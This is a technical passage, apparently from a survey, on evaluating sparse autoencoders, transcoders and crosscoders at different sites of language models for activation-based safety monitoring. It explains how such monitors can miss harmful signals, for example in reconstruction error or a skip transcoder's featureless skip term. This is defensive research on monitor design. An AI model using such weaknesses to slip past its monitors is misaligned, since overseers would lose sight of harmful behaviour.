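These two measures can rank sites differently because unexplained variance compares the error with the site's own variance, while added loss depends on what the error does to the rest of the model. Suppose an MLP output has 40% of the residual stream's norm. Two dictionaries, one trained on the MLP output and one on the stream, both leave 20% of the variance unexplained. If we take variance to be squared norm, the MLP output's variance is 0.4² = 0.16 of the stream's, and the errors are:

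- 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.032 of the stream's squared norm for the MLP dictionary
- 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 of the stream's squared norm for the stream dictionary

The stream dictionary therefore adds about six times as much squared error to the stream as the MLP-output dictionary does, although both have the same score. Deleting the MLP output would cause an error of only 0.16, which is less than the stream dictionary causes in normal use.

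The example considers only the size of the error, but its direction also matters. Later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others, while squared error treats them all alike. To correct for this, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their Gemma 3 dictionaries with an extra term in the training objective, the KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) between the model's predictions with and without the dictionary.

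### Three suites, two rankings

Gemma Scope gave the first large comparison of sites in 2024. Lieberum and colleagues measured both errors on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Unexplained variance was roughly the same at all three sites, but added loss was consistently higher for residual-stream dictionaries than for attention and MLP dictionaries with similar numbers of active features. They attribute this to the stream being a bottleneck between earlier and later layers. Any one attention or MLP layer adds only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in its output changes the stream little. They also note that replacing the stream with its average harms the model far more than replacing a single layer's output with its average. McDougall and colleagues found the same pattern a year later in Gemma 3.

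He, Shu and colleagues got a different result. They trained dictionaries at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that those on the residual stream were generally best on all three measures: number of active features, explained variance and added loss.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a suite called Qwen3-Instruct SAE. For Qwen3-1.7B, the suite includes dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 features at all three sites in every layer, trained with targets of 80 and 160 active features. In both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, dictionaries on the residual stream and the MLP output preserved the model's performance better than those on the attention output.

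| Suite | Models | Sites | Where it reads attention | Sites that best preserve predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | All three | Joined head outputs, before W_O | Attention, MLP |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | All three | Joined head outputs, before W_O | Attention, MLP |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | All three | Attention output, after W_O | Stream |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3, instruction-tuned | All three | Attention output, after W_O | Stream, MLP |
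| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | Stream only | Not covered | No comparison |

Coverage is less even than the table suggests. Gemma Scope 2 has million-feature dictionaries only for the residual stream, at four layers of each model. He, Wang and colleagues cover only the residual stream in layers 0 to 8 of Qwen3-8B. Anyone comparing sites on a model that only Qwen-Scope covers, such as Qwen3.5, will have to train the attention and MLP dictionaries themselves.

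### Why the rankings disagree

The metric is the most likely source of the disagreement between Gemma Scope and Qwen3-Instruct SAE. He, Wang and colleagues call theirs "Delta LM loss", as Lieberum and colleagues do, but they describe it as the extent to which the model recovers its original performance, and they give no formula. It may therefore be a normalised score like the one that Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*:

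loss recovered = 1 − (added loss with the dictionary) / (added loss with the site set to zero)

The percentage of loss recovered depends heavily on how much the loss rises when the site is set to zero. Suppose a stream dictionary adds 0.16 to the loss, and setting the stream to zero adds 8. The dictionary has recovered 98% of the loss. Now suppose an attention dictionary adds 0.02, and setting that one attention output to zero adds 0.1. This dictionary has recovered only 80%, even though it adds an eighth as much loss as the stream dictionary.

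Kissane and colleagues' attention dictionaries recovered 76% to 99% of the loss across the twelve layers of GPT-2 Small, and 75% at a middle layer of Gemma-2B. We can't compare these figures with the loss added by a residual-stream dictionary unless we know how much zeroing each layer increases the loss.

A normalised score can't explain Llama Scope's result on added loss, though, because Llama Scope defines added loss as a plain difference. Its explained variance does favour sites with a large average activation, because it divides by ‖x‖² instead of by the squared distance from the average. If the average vector accounts for 90% of the squared norm at some site, a dictionary that always outputs that vector explains 90% of the "variance" without using any features, but none on the centred definition. This choice of baseline doesn't affect the result on added loss.

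The hook point (the exact step at which a tool reads or replaces the vector) also differs. Because the Gemma suites read attention before W_O and the normalisation, their attention dictionaries could look either worse or better:

- W_O amplifies some directions and shrinks others. A dictionary trained before it may spend features on directions that W_O nearly removes, which would raise added loss.
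- The normalisation corrects errors of overall size. If a reconstruction is 10% too short in every coordinate, the vector that reaches the stream still has the right length, which would lower added loss.

Kissane and colleagues expect to find the same features before and after W_O, because W_O is linear. They read before it to tell which heads contribute to each feature. Even if they are right about the features, the reconstruction errors at the two sites can be quite different.

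The models also differ in whether they normalise what each sublayer writes. Gemma 2 and 3 do, while Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 do not, so a single layer in either of the latter can write a very large vector. Reconstructing such a vector badly at a sublayer output could do a lot of damage, which may partly explain the Llama result. He, Shu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that several layers may each write a small part of the same feature, and a dictionary trained on any one layer's output cannot distinguish these fragments from noise.

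Some of the Qwen3 attention dictionaries may also have trained badly. Those with 65,000 features preserved performance less consistently than those with 16,000, and at layer 2 the larger dictionary had unusually low explained variance. Even within one experiment, explained variance and preserved performance ranked the sites differently. In Qwen3-4B, attention dictionaries explained a large share of the variance and middle-layer MLP dictionaries explained noticeably less, but the MLP dictionaries preserved performance better.

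(He, Wang and colleagues once call their MLP site the "post-MLP residual", which could mean the block output. The middle layers of Qwen3-4B make this unlikely, because explained variance there was high for the stream and low for the MLP site.)

Applying any of these rankings to another model would be a mistake. Someone choosing between dictionaries should measure plain added loss at each site on the model they will monitor, using equal numbers of active features. They should also report the loss added by zeroing that site alongside each result.

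### How a few very large activations distort the scores

Unexplained variance has another problem on the residual stream. In many models, a few coordinates take enormous values at a few token positions, often including the first. Early MLP layers produce these "massive activations", which mark tokens that attention heads weight heavily almost regardless of the text. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) examined the middle layers of ten models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and found that a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), held between 70% and 99.9% of the stream's variance.

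Let w be PC1's share of the variance. The total unexplained variance is a weighted average of two parts:

total = w × (unexplained along PC1) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

Dictionaries rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so the term for PC1 is close to zero, which gives

unexplained elsewhere ≈ total / (1 − w)

In GPT-2, PC1's share of the variance, w, is 0.97, so the unexplained share of the variance outside PC1 is about 33 times the reported unexplained share. A dictionary that explains 99.6% of the total variance leaves roughly 14% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. PC1 mostly reflects a few special tokens, so almost anything a safety monitor might look for is likely to be outside it.

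Public dictionaries differ a lot in how much this affects them. Delisle and Tan divided the unexplained variance outside PC1 by the total unexplained variance for each dictionary. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, and 98.8 for Qwen-Scope. The comparison is a little unfair to Qwen-Scope, because its developers removed extreme activations before training. When Delisle and Tan applied a similar filter, which removed about 0.8% of activations, the ratio fell to about 1.03.

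The effect therefore doesn't undermine Gemma Scope's finding that unexplained variance is similar across sites. It does matter for Gemma Scope 2, where the stream's typical error outside PC1 is about twice what the score implies, and it could matter more for Qwen3-Instruct SAE if those dictionaries include the extreme activations. Delisle and Tan measured only the residual stream, so the size of the effect at attention and MLP outputs is unknown. It presumably affects MLP layers that write the massive activations but may not affect layers that don't.

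Leaving the first token out of the calculation is an easy partial fix. It cut PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Massive activations also make individual features less trustworthy. A dictionary can rebuild PC1 from one feature that points along it, or from several that point partly along it and cancel in other directions. Both solutions can have the same TopK loss, so training runs that use different random seeds learn different features. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero, then looked for a feature with a similar direction in a second run. In the five worst-affected models, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match on average, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Monitors built on the top-ranked features in these models would therefore rely mostly on features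 that may not reappear if the dictionary is retrained.

Their remedy is to remove PC1 from the activations, train the dictionary on the rest, and add PC1 back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 fell in every model, by 0.8% to 33.9%, and added loss fell by up to 44%. For an existing dictionary, excluding features from the ranking is enough if their directions have a squared cosine of 0.01 or more with PC1. This excludes at most 4% of the features.

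### A safety signal in the part the dictionary misses

Call the reconstruction error e, so that x = x̂ + e. A linear probe with weights w then gives

w·x = w·x̂ + w·e

A monitor built on the dictionary cannot read the last term, e, so it will fail if most of the safety signal is there, even if the dictionary has excellent scores.

This can easily happen, because a signal can be reliable and still be a tiny part of the variance. Suppose a site has a total variance of 100. Along one direction, the averages for harmful and harmless prompts are 2 apart, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5. By the formula in the previous section, a probe along this direction has an AUROC of Φ((2 / 0.5) / √2), or about 0.998. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the variance along the direction is 1.25, with 1 from the gap between the averages and 0.25 from the spread within each group.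 A dictionary that ignored this direction could still explain 98.75% of the site's variance.

A dictionary is more likely to omit the gap between harmful and harmless texts when it is trained on ordinary text. If only one text in a thousand is harmful, the gap contributes 0.001 × 0.999 × 2² ≈ 0.004 to the variance, compared with 1 when half are harmful, so a feature for it would barely reduce the training loss.

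Training rescales each site separately, so the same signal can also meet the minimum feature size, a² > λ, at one site and miss it at another. In the earlier example, the MLP output has 0.16 of the stream's squared norm. If λ is 0.0006 at both sites and this layer alone writes a signal with a squared size of 0.0002 on the stream's scale, a stream dictionary will drop it. On the MLP output's scale, the signal's squared size is 0.0002 / 0.16 = 0.00125, so an MLP-output dictionary will keep it.

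The reverse can happen when several layers write the same signal. Suppose five such MLP layers each write it at a squared size of 0.00005 on the stream's scale. That is about 0.0003 on each MLP's scale, so all five MLP dictionaries drop it. In the stream the five writes add up to five times the strength and 25 times the squared size, or 0.00125, and the stream dictionary keeps it. (Dictionaries that span several layers, which the next section discusses, aim at signals of this kind.)

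Indirect evidence suggests that sparse dictionaries may miss safety-relevant features. Most public dictionaries were trained on base models and ordinary text, while monitors usually run on chat models. Lieberum and colleagues applied dictionaries from base Gemma 2 9B to answers from the chat version. Added loss was almost as low as with dictionaries trained on the chat model itself, but the gap in unexplained variance was larger. They speculate that chat training adds new features that have little effect on next-token prediction. Refusal might well depend on some of these features, in which case low added loss would not show that a dictionary captures them. He, Shu and colleagues found lower added loss on chat data than on ordinary text (0.090 against 0.162 for the layer-15 dictionary), but they attributed this to the chat task being less sensitive to errors.

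Reconstruction error also varies with the kind of text and the position within it. Lieberum and colleagues found the highest added loss on European Parliament proceedings in many languages, probably because the training text was mostly English. In Gemma 2 9B, the error of attention and stream dictionaries rose with position in the text before levelling off. He, Shu and colleagues trained on passages of 1,024 tokens and tested on documents of 8,192. Over the last 1,024 tokens of those documents, the error was 12% higher than on the training data. A monitor for long or multilingual conversations therefore needs its dictionary's error measured on that kind of text.

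The most direct check is to fit the same linear probe on x, x̂ and e. The dictionary has kept the signal if the probe on x̂ performs as well as the one on x, and has missed it if the probe on e does well while the one on x̂ does badly. The evaluations of Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Qwen3-Instruct SAE don't include this test, though it needs only a labelled dataset and a few minutes of computation. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work by Engels and colleagues showing that a linear function of the input can predict much of an SAE's error, so there is no reason to treat e as random noise.

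### SAE features against plain probes

SAE features can't contain information that the activation lacks, since the encoder computes them from the activation alone. A probe on the features can still beat a linear probe on the activation if the features make that information easier to use. Because the encoder is nonlinear, a linear probe on its output can draw boundaries that a linear probe on the activation cannot. A probe on a few well-chosen features might also need fewer labelled examples than one on thousands of raw coordinates.

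Evidence on safety data is thin and does not clearly favour either kind of probe. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes the results of earlier comparisons as mixed. One found that SAE features gave a minor improvement, and stressed the value of taking each feature's maximum over all tokens and of fine-tuning the dictionary on data from the task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) discusses an experiment by Bricken and colleagues on synthetic data about biological weapons, in which SAE probes sometimes had an advantage when they combined evidence from several tokens.

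Pooling may account for a good part of these gains. A feature is zero on most tokens, so its maximum over a conversation is a sensible record of whether it appeared anywhere. The maximum of a raw stream coordinate is much less informative because a single coordinate has no particular meaning. An SAE probe with maximum pooling will therefore tend to beat a plain probe with mean pooling on long texts where the harmful part is short. But plain probes can also use softmax or window pooling, and changing only the pooling rule moved a plain probe's score by 47 points in one test in the previous section. The gains can be credited to the dictionary only if SAE probes also beat plain probes with well-chosen pooling.

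Sparse dictionaries should also be compared with a stronger baseline. *Investigating task-specific prompts* found that plain probes did significantly better when the model first received a prompt about the monitoring task, especially with little training data or on out-of-distribution data. Those are the conditions in which a dictionary might be expected to help most. The drawback of prompting is extra computation, because the monitor has to process the text again instead of reusing activations from the model's normal run.

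Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily make a better probe. Delisle and Tan trained some classifiers on 20 features from their standard dictionaries and others on 20 features from the versions without PC1, using four public datasets on sentiment, news topics and emotions. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point in every model, although the versions without PC1 had up to a third less reconstruction error outside PC1. They also cite work by Saraswatula and Klindt in which rescaling the activations before training improved probes on a few features but made reconstruction worse. None of these results come from safety data, but they are a reason not to choose a monitor's dictionary or site by reconstruction scores.

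A plain probe on raw activations is the better default for a monitor when labelled data is available. It takes less compute, has no reconstruction error, and works at sites without a trained dictionary. SAE features are more promising for finding out what such a probe has learned. If the features most active on its false alarms respond to bullet points or long documents, the probe has probably picked up formatting, and its developer can add matched examples before deployment. McDougall and colleagues list using SAEs to find such spurious correlations among the open problems for their suite.

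## Whether a feature or direction found at one site holds at another

Developers often want to use a probe or dictionary from one site at another. For example, a team with only Qwen-Scope's stream dictionaries might try to reuse a stream feature at an MLP output. Whether this works depends on what "the same feature" means. It could mean that the concept is readable at both sites, that the same vector can be used to read it at both, or that the same vector changes behaviour at both. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

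### A test for each claim

| Claim | Test at the new site | What the test keeps from the old site |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is readable at both sites | Retrained probe | Examples and labels |
| The same vector reads it at both sites | Frozen probe | Examples, labels and weight vector |
| The same vector changes behaviour at both sites | Frozen steering vector | Steering vector and prompts |

A probe retrained at the new site passes most easily, but it may have learned a different cue. For example, the old probe may respond to a request's harmful intent while the new one responds to alarming words that usually accompany it. Both would then score well on the same test set. Comparing their scores prompt by prompt can reveal the difference if the prompts include some with only one of the two cues, such as a harmless question about a pathogen.

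A frozen probe needs two comparisons, with a retrained probe at the new site as the ceiling and random directions as the floor. The deception directions in *Confidently Deceptive* fell to that floor merely by moving to another token position. (Researchers also run the test between versions of a model, as in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026).)

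The steering test adds the same vector v at the new site and measures behaviour, such as the refusal rate, with random vectors of the same length as a control. It cannot distinguish the MLP output from the block output in the same layer, because the block output is x_mid + m and adding v to either gives identical results. In Gemma 2 and 3, this holds only if v is added after the output normalisation.

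### Moving a direction as it stands

The attention output, MLP output and block output share one vector space, because the layer adds them coordinate by coordinate. A direction found at one of them therefore needs no translation before use at another. But the two classes may not differ along that direction at the new site. Let w be the frozen probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and let Δ be the vector from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one at the new site. The gap between the average scores is

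w·Δ = ‖Δ‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Δ. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves the equivalent result for a probe that learns to tell squares from circles among red shapes and then has to do so among blue ones. The probe transfers fully if the two directions line up and not at all if they are at right angles. If the cosine is negative, its answers come out reversed.

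A probe's ranking can reverse within one layer. Suppose harmful prompts enter the layer with a value of 3 on the harm axis and attention adds -2, while harmless prompts enter with 0 and attention adds 0. A probe trained on the incoming residual stream gives harmful prompts the higher score. At the attention output, the same probe gives harmful prompts -2 and harmless ones 0, so it ranks every pair backwards and its AUROC is 0. A probe retrained there would learn the opposite sign and have an AUROC of 1.

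In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary that reads the residual stream just before an MLP and reconstructs both that stream and the MLP's output. Its features fell into three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, only in its output, and in both. The shared features' directions at the two sites were positively related on average, but weakly and with wide variation. These results come from a preliminary research note, but they are direct evidence that a concept can be readable on both sides of an MLP even when a probe trained on one side and applied unchanged to the other would read it poorly.

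Standardised inputs are a common source of mistakes in these tests. If a probe was trained on coordinates divided by their standard deviations, its weights don't apply to raw activations. *Refit the Probe* (2026) corrects this by dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate before using the direction anywhere. Keeping the old weights but standardising with the new site's standard deviations would change the direction. For example, if the weights are (1, 1) and the standard deviations are (1, 1) at the old site and (1, 10) at the new one, the direction on raw activations changes from (1, 1) to (1, 0.1). A frozen-probe test should refit only one offset and one overall scale.

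Head outputs do need a translation, since they are shorter than the stream. Let W_h be the slice of the output matrix W_O that belongs to head h. A steering vector, decoder vector or difference-of-means direction v at the head becomes W_h v in the stream. Probe weights go the other way. The score that a probe w on the attention output gives to this head's contribution is

w·(W_h r) = (W_hᵀ w)·r

so W_hᵀ w is the equivalent probe on the head output r. In Gemma 2 and 3 the developer must also multiply W_h v by the gain of the output normalisation. That fixes the direction, but the normalisation still makes its length vary from token to token.

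### A ranking that survives and a threshold that fails

Suppose a probe at an MLP output gives the score z = 4u - 4, where u is the activation's value along w, and flags a prompt when z is above zero. A developer then applies the probe unchanged to the block output, where u is larger because earlier layers have also written along w.

| Prompt | u at MLP output | Score | u at block output | Frozen score | Refitted score |
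|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless A | 0.2 | -3.2 | 5.5 | 18.0 | -3.2 |
| Harmless B | 0.6 | -1.6 | 6.3 | 21.2 | -1.6 |
| Harmful A | 1.4 | 1.6 | 7.9 | 27.6 | 1.6 |
| Harmful B | 1.8 | 3.2 | 8.7 | 30.8 | 3.2 |

Both harmful prompts score above both harmless ones at either site, so the AUROC is 1 at both. But the frozen probe flags all four prompts at the block output, so its false-alarm rate rises from 0 to 100%. Subtracting 24.4 from the frozen scores corrects the decisions but leaves the scores twice as far from zero as they should be, so Harmless B gets a 4% probability of harm instead of 17%. Halving the frozen scores and then subtracting 12.2 corrects both the decisions and the probabilities. A small labelled sample from the new site is usually enough to estimate this scale and offset, whereas retraining the probe means fitting thousands of weights.

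(The values at the block output in this example are an exact rescaling of those at the MLP output. In a real model the other components also add scatter along w, which lowers the AUROC, and refitting can't undo that.)

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reports a real example, although it moved probes of a vision model between two visual styles rather than between sites. The frozen probes' predictions still correlated with the true values, at 0.38 when moved one way and 0.53 the other. But their R² was -58.8, far below the 0 that always guessing the average would score. The experimenters had already centred the data for each style, so the problem was mostly scale. After they rescaled the output using half of the new data, R² rose to 0.16 and 0.31. The first R² alone would have made the direction look worthless, while correlation or AUROC alone would have made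 the probe seem ready to use with its old threshold.

### Matching the features of two dictionaries

Feature 500 of an MLP dictionary is unrelated to feature 500 of a residual stream dictionary, so anyone comparing two dictionaries has to match their features.

The method that needs the least compute doesn't run any text through the model. It takes a feature's decoder vector and finds the decoder vector in the other dictionary with the highest cosine similarity to it. Some feature always has the highest cosine, so whether it counts as a match depends on the threshold. In the 2,304 dimensions of the smallest Gemma 2 model, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given vector would have a cosine of about 0.08 with it. A cosine of 0.3 is well above that, but one vector then accounts for only 9% of the other's squared length.

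*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) uses 0.3 as its threshold between neighbouring layers.

| Step between layers | GPT-2 Small, features without a match | Gemma 2 2B, features without a match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 86.8% | 82.8% |
| 1 to 2 | 16.0% | 51.9% |
| Later steps | 30–40% | Under 5% |

Most features from the first layer don't carry over. This is consistent with that layer encoding which token is present, before the model has added much context. The threshold is loose, so the low figures for later Gemma layers are less impressive than they look.

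Cosine similarity compares only what two features write, so it can falsely match features whose encoders differ and that activate on different texts. It can also miss a true match when an MLP writes the same concept along a new direction. To remove duplicates from their multi-layer dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues instead used the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector, which estimates how strongly the earlier feature's output would activate the later feature.

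A single feature also doesn't usually capture the whole of a probe's direction. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that, for 17 concepts, the highest cosine between a concept's direction and any Gemma Scope feature ranged from 0.51 to 0.84, so the best feature leaves out 29% to 74% of the direction's squared length.

Another method is to run both dictionaries on the same text and correlate the strengths of their features. This can match a feature across sites even if its direction has changed, but it also matches features for different concepts that happen to occur together. For example, a feature for explosives and one for terrorist attacks might correlate strongly in news text, but only the explosives feature might be active when a user asks how to make a bomb. Rare features also need a lot of text, since one that is active on one token in 100,000 will appear only about ten times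 in a million tokens.

The strictest method replaces one feature's contribution with the other's and checks whether the model's output stays the same. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which matched features between training runs on a vision model, recommends reporting both how many pairs pass a test on the output and how many have high cosine similarity. A swap can also leave the output unchanged because neither feature affects it on the chosen texts, so the experimenter should first confirm that deleting the original feature changes the output.

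### Tracing features through a layer

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used cosine similarities between decoder vectors to trace where stream features come from. For each feature at a block output of Gemma 2 2B, they found the closest feature in the incoming stream, in the attention output and in the MLP output. A close match only in the incoming stream suggests the layer passed the feature on. A close match only at a sublayer output suggests the layer created it, and close matches at both suggest the layer modified it. One layer-7 feature for measurements in particle physics had a cosine of 0.82 with an MLP feature but only 0.3 with its closest match in the incoming stream, so the MLP probably wrote most of it.

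Laptev and colleagues couldn't use Gemma Scope's attention dictionaries because those reconstruct the joined head outputs, which have 2,048 dimensions in this model rather than 2,304. They trained their own on the attention output instead. Passing the existing decoder vectors through W_O and the gain would also have produced directions they could compare.

The researchers then checked the matches on web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code, recording which of a feature's three matches were active on the same token. The most common result was that none were, so cosine matching often fails to find a source. After layer 18, fewer features came from the MLP alone and more from the incoming stream, so the later layers seem to create fewer new features. Attention rarely appeared as a source in Gemma but appeared much more often in Llama-3.1-8B, where the researchers used the Llama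 Scope dictionaries. They suspect that their own attention dictionaries were poorly trained, which would have made attention look unimportant in Gemma.

Removing a matched source can also fail to switch off the stream feature. The researchers tested this at layers 6, 12 and 18. Removing the closest match worked better than removing a random one of the five closest, which shows that cosine similarity carries causal information. But when a feature had several active sources, they usually had to remove all of them to switch it off, so intervening on a single matched feature may leave the concept intact.

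In one steering experiment, researchers tried to keep a model from discussing physics by weakening matched features across many layers. This worked better than weakening only the ten features they started with, and the result depended less on the strength chosen. Promoting a topic over many layers also made it more prominent, but sometimes made the text less coherent. The physics test used only one prompt and is weak evidence about refusal or deception. Changing more features also makes a larger total change, which may explain part of the gain.

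Tracing a feature back through earlier layers may be more useful for predicting the side effects of steering. In an earlier experiment, strongly steering a layer-12 feature labelled "London" had produced text about fashion. Laptev and colleagues traced this feature back and found that its matches in earlier layers were about fashion.

### One dictionary for every layer

Researchers can avoid matching features across layers by training a single dictionary on all layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, did this for the residual streams of several small models, treating each layer's activation as a separate training example. They expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active in later layers, since the stream carries information forward.

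To test this, they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over the layers. Over 10 million tokens, the variance in layer for a typical feature was 54% to 88% of the variance for all features together, so most features were active at many different layers. But on any one token, a feature's variance was only about 1% to 10% of its variance over all tokens, so it might be active only at layer 5 on one token and only at layer 12 on another. A monitor that reads such a feature at a fixed layer would miss many of its activations. The monitor could take the feature's maximum over all layers, but would then need a higher threshold to limit false alarms.

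Changes in a concept's direction between layers may partly explain this pattern. Each feature in a multi-layer dictionary has the same direction at every layer, so a concept whose direction changes with depth will appear as several features, each active at only a few layers. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this with a tuned lens, a learned linear map that translates each layer's activations into the final layer's basis. Features then stayed active across more layers on individual tokens, but their spread across layers over all tokens fell, and the overall pattern changed little.

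The dictionaries reconstructed activations about as well as single-layer ones trained the same way, but not accurately enough to replace the original activations without making the model's predictions much worse. With 32 active features, they left 8% to 11% of the variance unexplained in the Pythia models and raised the loss by 0.40 to 0.57. An increase of 0.40 cuts the probability of the correct next token by about a third. For Gemma 2 2B, the loss rose by 1.48.

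### Dictionaries that span sites

A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts an MLP's output from its input. Its equations are those of an SAE, except that x is the MLP's input and the decoder is trained to match the MLP's output. An SAE on the MLP output can describe only what the MLP wrote, whereas a transcoder also describes which inputs led to it.

A skip transcoder adds a term W_skip x to its prediction, so its features do not have to account for the linear part of the MLP.

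A crosscoder has one list of features for several layers. Its encoder adds up evidence from all of them, and a separate decoder for each layer rebuilds that layer's activation:

f = ReLU(Σ_l W_enc,l x_l + b_enc), x̂_l = W_dec,l f + b_dec,l

Unlike a multi-layer SAE, a crosscoder allows a feature's direction to change with depth. Lindsey and colleagues found that directions in an 18-layer model changed substantially, even across layers where the feature stayed strong, although they were much more stable than expected by chance.

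Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared transcoders with SAEs on MLP outputs. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) compared crosscoders with SAEs on eight layers of the residual stream, and introduced the fmxcoder, a crosscoder whose layers share part of their weights.

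| Source | Model | Measure | SAE | Spanning dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Pythia 160M | Rise in loss | 1.10% | Transcoder 1.23%, skip transcoder 0.73% |
| Paulo and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | Rise in loss | 1.50% | Skip transcoder 1.00% |
| Paulo and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Rise in loss | 1.60% | Skip transcoder 0.53% |
| Demou and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Unexplained variance | 7.4% | Crosscoder 13.0%, fmxcoder 6.4% |
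| Demou and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Unexplained variance | 13.0% | Crosscoder 21.9%, fmxcoder 13.7% |

The skip transcoders' advantage in fidelity comes from the skip term, since plain transcoders did slightly worse than SAEs. The skip term has no features, so if the MLP passes on a harmful signal through a roughly linear operation, W_skip can reproduce the signal without activating any feature a monitor could read. Paulo and colleagues found that probes on skip-transcoder features did about as well as probes on SAE features, with a small lead in later layers. The skip-transcoder features were also easier to describe. For features from Gemma 2 2B, a second language model given only a feature's description could tell whether a text activated it 79.6% of the time, against 75.8% for SAE features.

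Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, could check features against the truth, because they built a small language model in which only 8 of an MLP's 8,192 neurons are active at once. On average, the closest transcoder feature had a cosine of 0.709 with a neuron's true output vector, compared with 0.465 for the SAE. But the test favours transcoders, because this MLP has the same mathematical form as a transcoder. The MLPs of ordinary models don't. (In an image generator, *DifFRACT* (2026) found transcoders only equal to SAEs or modestly better.)

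Crosscoders are meant to give a monitor one score for a concept instead of a separate score at each layer. Demou and colleagues tested whether the features combine layers by zeroing the input from one layer at a time. Decoder weights were spread over nearly all eight layers, but a feature's activation typically depended on only about two. An error at the one or two layers a standard crosscoder feature depends on can therefore keep it from activating, so the feature isn't equivalent to eight independent readings of a concept.

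Standard crosscoders also did worse than SAEs in three of four models when Demou and colleagues used single features to classify texts by topic, language or sentiment. In Gemma 2 2B, the average F1 was 51.2 for the crosscoder and 64.8 for SAEs. The best fmxcoder reached 81.9, but probably not by combining layers. In the model for which Demou and colleagues plot this, its features depended on about two layers, like the standard crosscoder's. Randomly hiding layers during training doubled that number but lowered F1 in Gemma to 73.0. None of the tasks involved safety, and the experiments didn't cover attention or MLP outputs.

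A crosscoder that reads every layer can't give a score until the model has computed them all. McDougall and colleagues avoid this delay for Gemma 3 by having each feature read only one layer and reconstruct that layer and later ones. Their crosscoders cover four layers of each model. They also provide skip transcoders for every layer, but cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

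Fidelity is still a serious limit for cross-layer transcoders. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained them on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B with 360 active features per token. With ten active features in every layer, the transcoders left 27.6% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained on average, and more than 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting training divide the 360 features between layers lowered the average only to 27.1%, and the figures for layers 15 to 19 by 1.3 to 1.6 points. Probes for harmful behaviour tend to work well from about this depth onwards, so the transcoders are least accurate close to where they might be most useful for monitoring.

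Cross-layer transcoders are mainly used to trace how a model arrived at an output. In the best version, about 62% of the prompt's influence on the predicted token, measured over 100 prompts, passed only through features. The rest involved reconstruction errors, which nobody can interpret. Zhuo and colleagues also cite an argument by Lange and colleagues that training pushes these dictionaries toward unfaithful circuits. An early feature can write directly to every later layer with little extra penalty in training, so a trace may place a step at layer 3 that the model carries out at layer 20. A team could use such a trace to form a hypothesis about why a monitor raised an alarm, but should test that hypothesis by changing the original model's activations.

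## What a change at each site does to the rest of the model

An intervention can add a fixed vector to an activation, remove the activation's component along a direction, or apply a function that depends on the activation. Adding a fixed vector has exactly the same effect at several sites in a layer, but the other two can have quite different effects at sites separated by a single addition.

### When two sites are interchangeable

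In a pre-norm model such as Llama 3, the layer adds each sublayer's output to the stream unaltered. If v is a fixed vector and the token positions are the same, three equalities hold exactly:

- Adding v to the MLP output is the same as adding it to the block output, because x_mid + (m + v) = (x_mid + m) + v.
- Adding v to the attention output is the same as adding it to the stream between attention and the MLP, because x + (a + v) = x_mid + v.
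- Adding v to the output of head h is the same as adding W_h v to the attention output, because W_h (r + v) = W_h r + W_h v.

Everything the model computes afterwards is then identical too. *Discovering Bias in Latent Space* (2024) uses an intervention of the third kind. It subtracts a bias vector from each chosen head's output before the output matrix, but then rescales the result to its original length. The total change therefore depends on the input, and the equality no longer holds.

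An attention head is the most restrictive of these sites. In Gemma 2 9B, one head can change the residual stream only within a 256-dimensional subspace of its 3,584 dimensions, though a layer's 16 heads together can in principle reach any direction.

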